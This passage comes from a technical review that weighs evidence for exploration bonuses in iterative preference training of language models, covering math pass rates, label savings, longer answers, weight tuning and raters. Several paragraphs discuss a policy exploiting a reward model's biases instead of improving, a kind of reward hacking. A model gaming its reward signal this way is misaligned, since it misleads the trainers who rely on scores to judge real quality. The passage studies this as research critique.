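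Tests with two alternatives to the usual KL penalty support part of their theory. They predicted that the generic, uncalibrated bonus would pull a policy back toward the reference under these penalties, and it did worse than DPO in three of four tests, by 1.2 to 3.6 points.

### Mathematics problems that the model often gets wrong

Chat benchmarks may be a poor place to look for the benefits of exploration, because a tuned model already writes reasonable answers to most questions. Li, Oh and Li therefore ran a further test on mathematics problems. They started with 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts. A program checked the answers, and each training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. The scores are the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 16 attempts:

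| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| −π bonus | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% |
| 1/π bonus | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| arctanh bonus | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% |

This is the best evidence that a bonus can help. The labels come from a checker instead of a reward model whose biases the policy could exploit, and the gain on OlympiadBench is large. The AIME result adds little, because that exam has only 30 problems and the gain is less than two problems.

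The test doesn't involve very rare solutions, though. A problem the model solves in 30% of attempts has a 49% chance of surviving the filter, and a problem it never solves can't provide a correct solution for a pair. The paper also doesn't report the starting model's score. Iterative DPO tends to make a model's solutions less varied, so the bonus may have preserved solutions the model could already find instead of helping it discover new ones. Either effect would be an improvement for a user who can check 16 answers.

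### Labels needed to reach a set score

The main argument for exploration is that it saves labels. To measure this, a trial would fix a target score and count the labelled comparisons each method needs to reach it. The papers on loss-based bonuses instead fix the number of labels and compare the scores. A two-point gain can then mean a large or small saving in labels, depending on how steeply scores rise as labels are added.

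A rough estimate is possible from the scores after each round. The next table joins them with straight lines, assumes that every round uses the same number of labels, and finds when each method reached the score that DPO had after three rounds:

| Method and test | DPO's score after three rounds | Rounds needed with the bonus | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 2.4 | 19% |
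| XPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 2.6 | 14% |
| SE-POPO, held-out prompts | 72.37 | 2.8 | 6% |
| XPO, held-out prompts | 72.37 | 2.9 | 4% |

Even if these differences are real, they are tiny compared with the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured when they combined online updating with choosing uncertain pairs.

The number of rounds saved also depends on the target score. On Llama, DPO scored 33.91 on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds and then fell to 33.17. By the same straight-line method, DPO first reached 33.17 after about 1.75 rounds, while SELM took about 1.85. SELM therefore saved no rounds at that score, but it later reached 34.67, which DPO never did.

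Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing label savings directly. Their Zephyr-based SELM model beat a DPO model trained on twice as much data in a head-to-head comparison. But DPO's score had risen by only 0.07 points between its second and third rounds, so doubling its data may have barely improved it. The win is therefore weak evidence that SELM reduces the labels needed by at least half.

Xie and colleagues say that XPO matches other models with far less preference data. They compare it with Dong and colleagues' model, which was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, while XPO generated two. The fourfold saving is therefore in generated responses, not in training pairs. XPO scored lower than Dong and colleagues' model on AlpacaEval 2 (29.35 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). But plain DPO with two responses per prompt also scored higher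 than Dong and colleagues' model on Arena-Hard, with 24.9, so exploration wasn't necessary to match that model there.

In COPO's test on a fifth of the data, COPO scored 28.3% after one round, while DPO needed three rounds to reach 28.2%. The apparent threefold reduction in rounds is misleading because COPO had not by then collected any responses from a policy trained with its bonus.

### Why a bonus can make responses longer

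In Chen and colleagues' trial, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,182 characters before preference training to 2,257 with DPO, 2,346 with XPO and 2,358 with SE-POPO. Most of the growth comes from DPO, and the bonuses make answers about 4% longer than DPO alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, which lowers the log-probability of sampled responses.

The token that ends a response shows how this could work. The model assigns it a probability at every step. XPO's bonus changes a logit in proportion to the current probability minus the reference probability, as in the example with responses A, B and C. Once DPO has trained the model to write longer answers, the model is less likely than the reference policy to stop at a given point. The difference for the ending token is then negative, so the bonus makes stopping even less likely.

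A small drop in the probability of stopping makes responses noticeably longer. A model that stops with a probability of 1% at each token writes 100 tokens on average, and one that stops with a probability of 0.9% writes 111. In these experiments, the sampled responses come from the policy at the start of the round, so the bonus amplifies any lengthening that the round's labels produce.

Chen and colleagues left out the half of SE-POPO's bonus that raises the log-probability of the policy's own responses, and they suspect that including it would counteract the lengthening.

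Exploration bonuses don't always make answers longer. SELM's answers were 1% shorter than DPO's on Zephyr and 1% longer on Llama, and VPO's were about the same length as DPO's. When COPO's answers on Zephyr grew longer in the last round, its raw win rate rose by a point but its length-adjusted win rate fell, so the judge probably favored longer answers. On Llama, COPO's reported lengths for the last two rounds are identical to DPO's, which may be another copying error.

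The win rates on held-out prompts, unlike AlpacaEval 2's, are not adjusted for answer length. If the reward model favours longer answers, length could explain part of SE-POPO's 1-point lead on those prompts.

### Choosing the weight

The weight on the bonus varies widely between trials. Xie and colleagues used 0.00001 in the first round, half of that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training, with β = 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.05, so the bonus was 5,000 times weaker in the first round. Chen and colleagues ran XPO with an initial weight 100 times larger, and it led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 in Xie and colleagues' trial. Unless the two implementations scale the bonus differently, this is a reason to doubt that the bonus caused the gain in Xie and colleagues' trial.

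Zhang and colleagues tried four weights for SELM's exploration bonus and used average reward on held-out prompts to choose 0.001 for Zephyr and 0.0001 for Llama. On Zephyr, a weight of 0.0001 made SELM almost indistinguishable from DPO, so exploration may also have contributed little to SELM's 1.5-point gain on Llama. However, Llama could be more sensitive to the bonus.

Trying several weights and reporting the best can also produce a gain by chance. If four weights are all no better than DPO on average and runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the four will beat a single DPO run by about 1.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the weight on a different measure from the one they report. They also first tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of rounds for DPO, then used the same settings for SELM, which if anything favoured DPO.

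The same issue affects the most consistent result in these trials. Li, Oh and Li tested three new bonuses on two models with three kinds of penalty, and the win rate was above DPO's in all 18 cases. If the bonuses did nothing, DPO would come last of four in all six settings only once in 4,096 tries. But if each bonus used the best of three weights, chosen on the same test, this would happen about once in 27 tries even then, so the result still favours the bonuses but much less strongly.

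A larger weight can also make training less steady. In the summarisation test, VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, and a smaller weight reduced the fluctuations. VPO's developers suspect that more varied data slows learning at first.

### Models in place of human raters

In these trials, a program checked the mathematics answers, and models supplied all the other labels. The labels for SELM, COPO and VPO's chat test came from a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models it rated. No people judged the results either.

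Chen and colleagues argue that the most realistic test uses the same rater for training and evaluation, because in practice the same group of people would do both. They see little use in benchmarks with a different judge. Their argument is reasonable for human raters, but when the rater is a reward model, a test with the same rater can't distinguish better answers from answers that exploit its biases.

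SE-POPO's results don't look like exploitation of the training rater's biases. Converted to a difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model, its lead over DPO was about 0.17 on AlpacaEval 2, which used an unfamiliar judge, and 0.05 on the held-out prompts, which the training rater judged. A policy that had mainly learned the rater's biases should have had a larger lead on the held-out prompts.

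Some indirect evidence about human preferences comes from Xie and colleagues, who note that the chat benchmarks have roughly 90% agreement or rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. This is good evidence that the benchmarks can rank models that differ widely, but much weaker evidence that people would notice a two-point difference between two versions of the same model.

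None of these trials can show whether people judge unfamiliar responses less reliably. Even a slight loss of reliability would matter, because the savings estimated above are small. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the information in a label on close pairs is proportional to the square of the rater's attention. If unfamiliar responses reduced attention to 93% of its usual level, each label would carry about 14% less information, which would cancel XPO's estimated saving on AlpacaEval 2.

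Reward models may have more trouble with unfamiliar responses than people do, because they learned from judgements of more ordinary ones. Their mistakes are also harder to correct, because a reward model that overrates some kind of response will do so every time, whereas other labels can outweigh one person's misreading. Replacing the reward model with people could therefore make exploration more or less useful. A trainer could find out by having two people label each pair of responses, with some pairs from an exploring policy and others from an ordinary one. If the people agreed less often on the exploring policy's pairs, even when the responses were equally far apart in quality, the trainer would have to weigh the extra noise against any saving in labels.
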